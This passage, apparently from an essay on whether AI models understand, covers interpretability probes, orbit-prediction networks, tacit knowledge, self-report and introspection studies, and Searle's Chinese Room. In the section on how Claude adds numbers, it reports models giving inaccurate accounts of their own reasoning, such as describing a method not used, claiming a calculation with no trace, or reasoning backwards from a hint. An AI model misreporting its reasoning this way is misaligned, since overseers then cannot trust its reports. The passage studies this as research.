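A feature that connects a thing's different appearances can also cause mistakes. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. In 2021, researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They also found neurons in the model that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. On Beckmann and Queloz's account, linking the word to the picture is part of having the concept. But CLIP seems not to have distinguished a phone from the word "phone", and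 telling them apart is also part of understanding what a phone is.

### What probes and interventions can establish

A successful probe means little without a comparison. Always guessing "empty" would have been wrong about 47% of the time, but the non-linear probe was wrong only about 25% of the time even on the untrained Othello network, because random weights preserve some information about the moves.

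An unsuccessful probe establishes even less. In 2022, linear probes seemed to show that Othello-GPT had no simple representation of the board, but the researchers had trained them to detect each disc's colour rather than whether it belonged to the player about to move. When probes can recover several descriptions of a situation from the same activity, their success doesn't show which one the network uses.

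Interventions help show whether a network uses the information it contains, but each one tests only certain outputs under certain changes. If a change has no effect, the network may still use the information, because another part can compensate. Li and colleagues ran into this problem with Othello-GPT. When they altered its representation of the board in a single layer, later layers partly restored the original, so the researchers had to alter several layers in turn.

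There is also more than one way to describe what an intervention has changed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for the thing in the world that the pattern responds to. An intervention acts on the pattern. Concluding that the pattern represents the Golden Gate Bridge, or anything else outside the network, takes a further argument, and philosophers disagree about what that argument needs. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level, and the best way to divide a network may likewise depend on what researchers want to explain.

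These methods can show that a network meets some of the proposed conditions for understanding. Probes and interventions together can show that it has an internal model and uses it, which Freeborn requires, and that the model captures how one thing depends on another, which matters to Grimm. They can't show that the network consciously grasps anything, which Bourget requires. They also provide little evidence of whether it could use the same model for a different task, which people consider an important part of understanding.

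### Predicting orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a network trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law of gravitation. The paper uses the example of the step from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law, which also applied to problems unrelated to predicting orbits.

Researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a solar system with a sun and up to ten planets. For solar systems outside the training data, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

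The researchers then gave the network a small amount of further training on a new task and looked at how it handled the remaining cases. One task was to give the force between each planet and its sun. According to Newton, this force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. After further training on 1% of the points in our own solar system, the network's forces for the other points were poor. The researchers next trained it on the size of the force in thousands of solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. When they gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

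The same researchers ran a similar test on networks trained on Othello. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on 100 labelled examples. A network that worked from the board should have given the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70, and one with no training on Othello scored 0.71. Training on Othello also lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.62 on a second measure, which was how well the network distinguished different boards. The trained networks tended to treat two boards alike if both allowed the same next moves.

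These results and the earlier ones can all be true, although they seem to contradict each other. Li and colleagues studied a network doing the task it had learned, and found that it used something very like a board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use the board when it had to learn something else, and mostly it didn't. A person who could follow a game of Othello from a list of moves could easily use the same mental board to count the discs on the edge.

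The test of Newton's law is demanding, though. Kepler understood a good deal about orbits and would have failed it. The five strange formulas describe the answers the network gave after further training on forces, so they don't show how it predicted orbits before that training.

### A reply from 2026

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more basic problem in the orbit network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 narrow bins and given every bin an arbitrary label, so the network began training with no information about which bins were close together. It had to learn this from examples, and learned it only roughly. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the positions from the network's internal activity, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, a network can't calculate distances, let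 alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

Using fewer bins helped a great deal. In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues found that doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good internal map. They also tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, without bins. Small errors then built up as the network predicted one position after another, but adding random noise to the positions during training made it much more robust. With these changes, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had.

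Liu and colleagues report that one further change led to a network that represented forces. They let it use only the most recent positions. The reason this might work is that, over a short time step, Newton's laws need only the last two positions:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

If a planet moves from 3 to 5 along some line and nothing pulls on it, it will next be at 2 × 5 − 3 = 7. If the Sun's pull contributes −0.1, it will be at 6.9. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can avoid calculating the pull by fitting a curve to the past positions and extending it. This is harder for a network given only the last few positions.

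The orbit study is therefore weak evidence that networks of this type cannot acquire a law of nature, but better evidence that they can predict accurately without acquiring one. Liu and colleagues' network also had help, because making it ignore the distant past built in an important fact about mechanics, that predicting motion doesn't require the distant past.

### Real but fractured understanding

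Freeborn reaches a similar conclusion from his own small experiment, also about planets. He imagines an inventor who presents the emperor Rudolf II with a mechanical neural network, and builds two versions of it on a computer, both trained on a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars.

The first version takes a date and gives Mars's position in the sky. In effect, it fits two smooth curves to the observations, one for longitude and one for latitude. It captures some real regularities, including the loops in which Mars seems to go backwards, but it contains no orbit. In the second version, the numbers that training adjusts describe an ellipse around the Sun, and fixed geometry turns the ellipse into a position in the sky. Training this version gave an orbital period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096. The modern figures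 are about 687 days and 0.093.

The difference between them illustrates what Freeborn means by fractured understanding. In the first version, an observation mainly affects the nearby part of the curve. In the second, every observation helps to fix the same ellipse, so evidence about one month is also evidence about every other. Freeborn hypothesizes that trained networks usually have real understanding that is closer to the first kind. He acknowledges that it is debatable how much of the second version's understanding belongs to the network, because he built in the ellipse and Kepler's law about the planet's changing speed.

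Freeborn thinks fractured solutions are common because there are so many of them and training finds them easily. Training improves a network in small steps, which usually lead to a patch that fixes some of the errors before they lead to a general principle. Once the errors are small, they do little to make the network reorganise. The addition network did reorganise, but only because weight decay kept penalising large weights.

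The hypothesis fits the evidence well, though partly because it is hard to contradict. Success on new cases counts as evidence that a network's understanding is real, and failure counts as evidence that it is fractured. To be testable, the hypothesis would have to predict where a particular network will fail. Freeborn partly does this by predicting sudden failures when a small change moves the input from one patch to another.

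In 2025, Akarsh Kumar and colleagues made a related proposal, the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. They compared small networks that each produced a single picture, such as a skull. Visitors to a website had "bred" some of these networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked and letting the networks behind them mutate. The researchers trained others in the usual way to produce the same pictures. In the bred skull network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth without altering the rest of the skull. In the conventionally trained one, changing a weight tended to distort several parts at once. The two pictures looked the same, so nobody could tell from them which network had the better organised rule.

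These networks are tiny, and each produces only one picture. A network that never has to draw a skull with its mouth open gains nothing from a separate control for the mouth. Language models have to deal with the same things in many different combinations, which may push them towards better organised representations.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Language models can be similarly uneven in what they write. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Marina Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time, but they often made mistakes when recognising examples, writing their own or editing existing ones. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that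 did not rhyme and, when asked whether the word rhymed, correctly said that it did not.

The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. The researchers mainly argue that an exam question is much weaker evidence about a model than about a student if the model's errors follow a different pattern from people's. An examiner can test a student by asking for a definition because people who can define a term can usually apply it as well.

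Students also recite definitions they can't use, but a student who knows what ABAB means and can hear that two words don't rhyme will seldom put one of them in the gap. Oddly, the model had all the relevant abilities but failed to combine them. On Hills's account, it would lack some of the control that goes with understanding, because it could explain the concept but not reliably apply the explanation to a new case. The figures are for models from 2025 and earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often the best models of late 2026 make this kind of mistake.

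### Good mechanisms beside crude ones

Beckmann and Queloz suggest that such failures can happen because a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work side by side with little coordination. Unlike Freeborn's patches, which mostly cover different parts of a subject, these mechanisms may all work on the same question at once.

When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the total is about 92. Others determine that its last digit is 5 or that its last two digits are 95. Together they produce the right answer. If someone asks Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, words such as "plays" and "sport" make every sport a more likely answer, while the name makes basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

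Some evidence suggests that this mixture is general. Merullo and colleagues (2025) developed a way to separate the weights that matter for many different inputs from those that matter for only a few. When they removed the narrowly used weights, the models became much worse at reciting text word for word and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept their ability to reason logically and answer questions about a provided text. This suggests that memorised answers and more general methods are at least partly separate inside a model.

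Cruder mechanisms can also interfere with a good one. Researchers studying logical arguments found a mechanism in language models that correctly processes an argument's form, whatever its subject. One of their test arguments was "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions." The conclusion follows from the premises, provided that some apples exist. But the models were less likely to accept this argument than a similar one about apples and fruit, because other mechanisms responded to how implausible the statements were.

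People make the same kind of mistake. Psychologists have long known that they tend to judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Beckmann and Queloz think people differ from models in that they can notice a shortcut and override it, and that they try to bring what they know under fewer principles. Claude 3.5 dates from 2024, and many later models reason in writing before they answer, which gives them more chance to catch such a mistake. Even so, a model that contains a sound mechanism for judging arguments may not have used it for a particular answer. A shortcut could also have produced a correct answer, so researchers would have to trace that answer and intervene on the mechanism to find out which one the model used.

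## Understanding a rule without being able to state it

Language models often cannot describe the mechanisms that produce their answers, and it is tempting to conclude that they do not understand what they have learned. The argument has two premises:

1. To understand a rule, one must be able to say what it is.
2. Machines that learn their rules cannot say what those rules are.
3. Therefore, these machines do not understand their rules.

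The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The second is true of MENACE and of the network that adds modulo 113, since neither can produce a sentence. Language models can talk about themselves, so researchers have to test whether it is true of them. The first premise is about understanding in general, so it has to hold for people too.

### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, held that people know more than they can tell, and called such knowledge tacit. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the resulting curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a bicycle leaning at an angle θ, the radius of the curve that balances it is

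radius = speed² / (g × tan θ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. At a lean of 5 degrees, a cyclist travelling at 3 metres per second needs a curve with a radius of about 10 metres. At twice the speed, the radius is about 42 metres. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and memorising it would not keep a beginner upright.

A defender of the first premise can reply that riding a bicycle is a skill, and that the premise doesn't require skills to be put into words. Expert judgment is harder to dismiss. In the 1980s, engineers could spend months interviewing experts to put their knowledge into computer programs, because the experts had trouble saying how they reached their decisions. Some engineers instead asked for examples of decisions and had a program find a rule that fitted them. Bloomfield's *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction* examines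 one such program, Expert-Ease, a commercial version of ID3. He warns that an expert may find the program's rule reasonable without ever having used that rule to make decisions.

Bloomfield gave Expert-Ease ten points on a graph, each labelled by whether it lay on the line Y = X. The program divided the graph into "yes" and "no" areas that fitted the ten points, but didn't find the obvious rule that the two coordinates are equal. A rule that reproduces an expert's decisions may likewise differ from the expert's own rule. But a doctor who diagnoses a disease well, even if she can't fully say how, surely understands it better than a student who recites the textbook criteria and misdiagnoses the patients.

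### Reber's artificial grammars

In the late 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber began studying whether people can learn rules without being aware of them. He used artificial grammars, which work like railway maps. Each stretch of track carries a letter, and a string of letters is grammatical if it spells out a route from the entrance to an exit. One grammar shown in the survey *Unconscious knowledge* produces strings such as VTVTM and XXRVTM.

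*Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* describes the usual procedure. People first memorise a set of strings. The experimenters then tell them that the strings followed rules, without saying what the rules were, and ask them to sort new strings by whether they follow the same rules. People typically do better than chance but can say almost nothing about the rules. In a later study quoted in the survey, people sorted 65% of strings correctly even when they said they were guessing, though this figure comes from only ten people.

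Psychologists still dispute Reber's conclusion that people can learn abstract rules unconsciously. One alternative is that people learn which letters go together. The string NVJTVJ, for example, contains the pairs NV, VJ, JT and TV. *Cross-cultural differences in implicit learning of chunks versus symmetries* notes that the permitted pairs and triples capture most of the structure of such grammars, and *Concurrent visual sequence learning* cites evidence that people may know some of these fragments consciously. Another alternative is that people judge how much a new string resembles the ones they remember. *Cross-situational word learning is both implicit and strategic* discusses computer modelling which suggests that this would be enough to explain their performance.

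If people sort the strings by familiar letter pairs, they can't state Reber's grammar because they never used it. They might be able to state the rule they used, but an experimenter who asks only for the grammar would count that answer as a failure. Even if they learned the grammar, a vague sense that some strings look right is a poor example of understanding. These experiments are good evidence that people can know things they can't put into words, but weaker evidence that they can understand a rule they can't state.

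Adjective order in English is a better example. English speakers say "a big red ball" and find "a red big ball" odd, but few could state the rule. They still understand the phrase. One could object that they understand only the phrases and not the rule itself, and in a sense that is right. A linguist who studies adjectives understands something about the rule that other speakers don't. But if the first premise refers to this kind of understanding, a machine could lack it and still understand what it uses the rule for, as most English speakers do.

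People also misreport the causes of their own choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position, and when asked about it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

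### Giving and following reasons

Some philosophers think that understanding differs from skill because it involves reasons. Hills expects someone who understands why a house burned down to be able to explain it and to follow another person's explanation. Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who builds on Sellars's work, claims more generally that having a concept means being able to use it in giving reasons and asking for them. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and might be as reliable as a person. But the person also knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green, and can say what would count against calling it red.

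This excludes the parrot and MENACE, but it gives the first premise less support than it seems to. Brandom requires people to give reasons, not to state the rules they reason by. He thinks people must already be able to reason in practice before they can state those rules.

If understanding a piece of reasoning required stating every rule used in it, nobody would understand any reasoning. A story that Lewis Carroll published in 1895 shows why. A tortoise accepts that A is true and that if A is true then B is true, but it refuses to accept B. Achilles writes down the missing rule: if A is true, and if A makes B true, then B is true. The tortoise accepts this too, but asks for another rule that would allow it to apply the new one, and so on without end. At some point, a reasoner has to draw the conclusion without stating another rule.

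A weaker premise still holds, namely that understanding why something is true requires being able to give reasons for it. A pupil who can do long division but can't explain at all why it works lacks this kind of understanding. To have it, the pupil doesn't need to know how their brain recalled that 7 × 8 = 56.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Language models readily explain their answers, but their explanations may not describe what they did. Claude's method for adding 36 and 59, described earlier, combines an estimate of about 92 with a separate calculation of the last digit, 5. Neither gives the sum alone, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

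When Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added two numbers, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones digits (6 and 9), carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such a guide. If so, it learned the two skills separately, and nothing in training forced its explanation to match its method.

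Other language models also seem to add by methods not taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. The height of a step can represent a number's size, and its direction from the centre something like the last digit. They propose that the models add by a version of the clock procedure found in networks trained on modular addition.

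Claude's explanation is a correct rule for adding 36 and 59, but it isn't the rule Claude used. It is unclear whether the first premise requires someone to state a rule that gives the right answers or the rule they actually used to reach a particular answer. The rule they used may be quite different, or even wrong.

Anthropic's other examples show that Claude's accounts of its reasoning are sometimes accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude's written steps matched what the researchers found inside it, including features for the square root of 64. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude said it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. When they also gave it a hint about the final answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find a step that would lead to it. The backward reasoning is better evidence of an inaccurate account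 than the missing calculation is, because the researchers' method detects only part of what happens in the model and could have missed a calculation.

### Putting a learned rule into words

A simple way to test a model is to teach it a rule through examples and then ask it to state the rule. Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) did this with rules such as "contains the word 'lizard'" in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* They gave the models strings of five words or numbers, each labelled "True" or "False". They also altered some strings, for example by misspelling a key word, to check that a model had learned the intended rule and not a similar one.

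They asked each model to state the three rules it applied best. Curie, a 13-billion-weight version of GPT-3, stated the rule correctly 1% of the time, the full GPT-3 7% and GPT-4 72%. They also trained GPT-3 further until it correctly sorted more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings for ten kinds of rule. When they asked this version to state 200 such rules, it got none right. After they trained it on correct explanations, it still scored zero on seven of the ten kinds.

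Like Reber's subjects, the trained GPT-3 could sort the strings but not state the rule. But most of this work dates from before June 2023, and the jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4 suggests that the failure was limited to particular models. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) reports a similar improvement in larger models, tested on real grammar. It compares the grammatical knowledge reflected in a model's probabilities with how well the model answers direct questions, and calls the difference the inarticulate gap. In the languages with the most resources, the gap for Google's Gemma 3 models fell from 47 percentage points with 1 billion weights to 7 points with 27 billion.

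Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, tested how well GPT-4 could state both the rule for a task and the rule it was using. They showed it sets of coloured shapes and told it which ones were "wudsy", a made-up word with a hidden definition. For each new set, GPT-4 wrote down its guess at the rule and then labelled the shapes. On rules that need only "and", "or" and "not", its written rule agreed with 96.3% of its labels. But by the end of the examples, its written rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1% of cases. When the true rule was "blue or small", for example, it wrote "small triangle or rectangle", which fitted 70% of the labels it had seen.

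GPT-4 was much better at stating a rule that matched its own labels than at stating the right rule. Loo and colleagues conclude that the written rule and the labels probably came from the same internal representation. However, GPT-4 wrote each rule before labelling the shapes, so it may have been following the rule it had just written rather than reporting one it already had. Asking for a rule may also have changed how it did the task, since its accuracy on the last quarter of the examples was 98.7% when it only labelled shapes and 93.4% when it also had to state a rule.

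Stating a rule and acting on it tend to go together. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that were better at stating the hidden rules also tended to play more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). For people, it was 0.85.

### Reporting habits that nobody described

A model that sees examples of a rule and then states the rule might be working it out from the examples, as anyone else could. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) avoided this by training a habit into a model's weights and then asking the model about it without showing any examples. In one case, they trained models to prefer risky choices, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. The models described themselves as risk-takers, although nobody had told them that they were being trained to take risks.

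Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). The share of answers that showed awareness of the trained habit was 100% for risky choices, 82% to 85% for writing insecure code, and 56% to 72% for a game in which the model tries to make the other player say a particular word.

They also found that a much simpler method, adding one fixed pattern to the model's internal activity without changing its weights, produced the effect about as well as training. The patterns for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, so the models had probably not acquired a general ability to observe themselves. A pattern that pushes a model towards everything to do with risk could change both its choices and its description of itself without the description depending on the choices.

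Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more precise. They trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary clients. Macbeth, for instance, was buying a flat. Each client had a secret weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, and always chose the option with the higher total. With just two attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are 60 for natural light and −30 for size. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for size gets

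60 × 0.9 − 30 × 0.8 = 30

and one that scores 0.5 and 0.1 gets

60 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.1 = 27

so Macbeth takes the first. GPT-4o saw 50 choices for each client but never the weights.

The researchers worked out from GPT-4o's later choices which weights it was using, and separately asked it to report them. The reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with those it used. The secret weights were random, so common sense would have been little help in guessing them, and an untrained copy's reports had a correlation of only 0.10 with them. The researchers then trained the model to report the weights of half the clients accurately, and the correlation for the other half rose to 0.74. This training also improved its reports about preferences that the researchers had not given it. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained, and 0.74 leaves about 45%.

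In October 2026, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau showed in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* that a model can learn such preferences well before it can report them. They saved copies of a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model during training. In an early copy, the model's choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended preferences but only 0.25 with its own reports. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had not trained the model to make reports. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose almost equally well but never became good at reporting.

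The researchers removed the effects of training layer by layer to find out what had changed. The later copy relied on layers five or six places earlier in the 64-layer network. They suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the parts that produce words to use it. They tested this in a smaller, 40-layer model by letting training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, and the model's reports became markedly more accurate.

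If understanding a rule required being able to state it, the model would have come to understand its clients' preferences between the earlier and later copies, even though its choices improved only modestly. That is hard to believe if understanding the preferences just means applying them correctly. It is more plausible if understanding depends on how widely a system can use what it has learned, because the later copy could use the same information both to make choices and to state the preferences, while the earlier copy could only make choices. On this view, being able to state a rule is one sign of understanding among several.

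### Guessing or looking inside

A correct report may still be a guess of the sort Nisbett and Wilson described. Researchers therefore test for privileged access, which a model has if it can predict or explain itself better than another model can with the same information. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in imagined situations, and found that these models predicted themselves better than other models trained on the same data could.

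In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used a harder task. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "Hint: A", and asked it to predict whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Without special training, it predicted the result exactly only 8.9% of the time, mostly because it predicted that its answer would stay the same. After training, it was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model with the same training. It also predicted the effects of changes to its own internal activity more accurately than Llama did (64.0% against 54.1%). Because training had changed Qwen3-8B, the trained copy was strictly explaining the original model rather than itself.

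*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. It describes a study in which each model's judgments about whether sentences were grammatical matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models do have privileged access to how they would behave, although success on one task does not reliably carry over to another.

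Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that even privileged access would not be enough for introspection in the full sense. They think a model must also represent its own internal states, not just be affected by them. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever its internal numbers became too large, and it would often be right without monitoring anything in their sense.

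They applied this objection to an experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who added patterns for particular concepts to Claude's internal activity and found that Claude could sometimes detect them. Singh and colleagues tried the experiment on four open models and added a condition in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its internal activity. The models often reported tampering in that condition too, which suggests that they had detected something odd without identifying its source. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives some support to the other side. It identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports an added pattern and where the model says the pattern is, while the visible text stays the same, but this is only indirect evidence that the model represents its own state.

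The second premise of the argument about understanding is that learned machines cannot say what their rules are. A model that accurately reports a preference it acquired in training is a counterexample, whether or not it does so by looking inward.

### Which rule understanding could require

The argument that a machine doesn't understand a rule because it can't state it seems convincing only because "the rule" can mean two things. If it means the rule the machine actually uses, the machine often can't state it, as with Claude's mental arithmetic, but understanding doesn't require that. Mathematicians understand addition without knowing how their brains recall that 6 + 9 = 15. If it means any rule for the task, it is more plausible that understanding requires being able to state it, at least when that means understanding why a method works, but Claude can state the rule for carrying.

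Its failure does not show that Claude understands addition. A model could recite the rule for carrying and then fail to apply it, as GPT-4o did with the definition of an ABAB rhyme scheme. A model that understands the rule should be able to use it to guide and correct its answers. If Claude's quick method gave 85 for 36 + 59, and Claude understood carrying, it should be able to work through the columns and find that the tens digit is one too low. Giving a correct answer alongside a correct rule is not enough evidence that a model can do this. In the experiments by Barman and colleagues, most of Qwen3-32B's correct five-digit sums came with faulty records of the steps it was supposed to follow.

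A chess network that produces only moves can't give reasons for them. By the weaker premise, it doesn't understand why its moves are good, but it may still have the tacit understanding that Freeborn attributes to grandmasters.

Understanding why someone made a particular decision does require knowing the rule they actually used. A loan officer may understand lending very well and be able to give a sound rule for approving loans, but if she doesn't realise that an applicant's accent influenced her, she doesn't understand why she refused the loan. Similarly, a model that chooses an answer because of a hint and then explains it entirely from the evidence has not understood why it gave that answer, even if it understands the subject.

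## The Chinese Room with a learned rulebook

When a language model accurately describes its own preferences, do the words mean anything to it? Philosophers treat this as a question about intentionality, the property of being about something. The term has no special connection with intending to do things. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate, but a vague anxiety with no object isn't about anything.

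The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought that the milk has run out seems to be about milk without anyone interpreting it, and philosophers call this original intentionality. MENACE's beads have only derived intentionality, because Michie decided which colour stood for which square. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett denies that original intentionality exists. He thinks that people attribute beliefs to one another, and to themselves, because doing so helps predict behaviour. Many other philosophers accept the distinction, and John Searle's case against computers relies on it.

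### Searle's room

Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but a program with stored information about restaurants could answer that he did not. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

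Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People pass in more Chinese symbols, and the rules, which identify symbols only by their shape, tell him which ones to pass back. Unknown to him, the people outside call what they pass in "questions" and what he returns "answers", and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English about a story. He knows that the English story is about a hamburger, but in Chinese he is only matching shapes. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

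Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Programs are formal. They deal with symbols by their shape, not their meaning.
2. Minds have contents. Thoughts are about things.
3. Form alone is not sufficient for content.
4. Therefore, running a program is not sufficient for having a mind.

Searle uses the room to argue that form is not sufficient for content. This conclusion is narrower than people often suppose. He denied that the right program would be enough to make a machine conscious, but he thought that brains are machines that think, and he left open whether people could build a thinking machine from other materials. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a recent defence of his position, stresses that he did not rule out machine consciousness.

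### Eighty volumes of numbers

In Searle's story, programmers write the rules and gradually get better at it. Suppose instead that training produced the rulebook. Chinese speakers wrote the text used in training, but nobody who knew Chinese wrote the rules, and nobody can read them as rules about Chinese. *A Chinese Room Containing a Stack of Stochastic Parrots* points out that the people who train such a system don't need to speak the language if they have suitable text and can handle its characters.

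*The Chinese Room*, from weights.press, is a rulebook of this kind for English. It is a manual for running GPT-1, an early language model, by hand. The model's 117 million weights fill 80 volumes, at 2,000 numbers to a page, while the instructions that people wrote take up only a few pages. The reader turns each piece of text into a number, looks up 768 weights for it, and takes the results through twelve rounds of multiplying and adding. The reader then scores all 40,478 pieces of text in the vocabulary and writes down the highest-scoring one. The volumes contain no rules about grammar or about particular subjects, such as hamburgers.

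A larger model shows how long the work would take. Each weight requires about one multiplication and one addition for every piece of text, so a network with 70 billion weights needs

70 billion × 2 = 140 billion operations

At one operation a second, without sleep, a person would take roughly 4,400 years to process one piece of text. A question of ten pieces and an answer of twenty would take about 130,000 years. With GPT-1, the person would need a little over seven years for each piece, which a computer produces in about 30 milliseconds.

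Dennett has argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that thinks too slowly cannot cope with its surroundings. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that even extreme slowness does not rule out thinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports him with the argument that meeting aliens who think a thousand times faster than people do would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. Still, the figures seem a reason for some caution about the thought experiment, since nobody can really picture a process this long and report what is missing from it.

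### Are learned rules still formal?

The man with the learned rulebook still goes by the shapes of marks on paper, so the premise that programs are formal seems as true as before. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, objects that even mechanical rule-following requires identifying a symbol as a symbol, which he counts as a minimal kind of meaning. This standard for meaning is too low, because a vending machine can sort coins by size and weight even though the coins don't mean anything to it.

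A better objection is that a running computer is more than a program. David Chalmers parodies Searle's argument: recipes are formal, form is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. This parody argument fails because a cook turns the recipe into a physical process, as a computer does with a program. Searle accepts that computers have physical effects, such as heat and humming. But he is attacking the view that only the program matters, whatever hardware runs it, and his opponents can't defend that view by appealing to the hardware. They can still say that the program matters because of how it organises the physical process, and they can say this whether people wrote the program or training produced it.

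### Where a learned rule's meaning could come from

The premise that minds have contents is about people, so the origin of the rulebook can't affect it. But a learned rulebook does raise a problem for Searle's account of why computers appear to have contents too. He says their apparent intentionality is entirely in the minds of the people who program and use them. The characters going in and out still have derived intentionality because Chinese speakers use them, but nobody assigned any meaning to the billions of numbers in between.

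Researchers sometimes assign a meaning to a model's features after the model has learned them. Anthropic's researchers labelled some features in Claude "Texas", and Searle could say that the features were about nothing until then. But the researchers could not choose any label they liked. Using theirs, they correctly predicted how Claude's answer would change when they swapped in the features for California. The people who first called milk "milk" could have picked a different word without getting anything wrong. The researchers' label is therefore more like a discovery than a decision, although they may have discovered only what the features do, and not that the features are about Texas in the way a thought is.

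In 1990 Searle considered whether programmers who speak Chinese could fix the meaning of a program's symbols by intending the system to process Chinese. He answered that the man in the room might get bored and decide that the symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window interprets them as stock-market predictions. He concluded that the symbols have no meaning of their own because they allow any number of interpretations.

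Training removes the programmers' intentions, so defenders of machine understanding can no longer appeal to them. This matters little, because those intentions could have supplied only derived intentionality. Reinterpreting the symbols is also harder than Searle suggests. Anyone can declare that a symbol stands for a chess move, but an interpretation that turned every conversation into a sensible game of chess would have to be absurdly complicated. Simple systems can have two good interpretations, as with the networks that could count as either adding or multiplying, but there is no reason to expect a second, equally good interpretation of a rulebook that can discuss anything.

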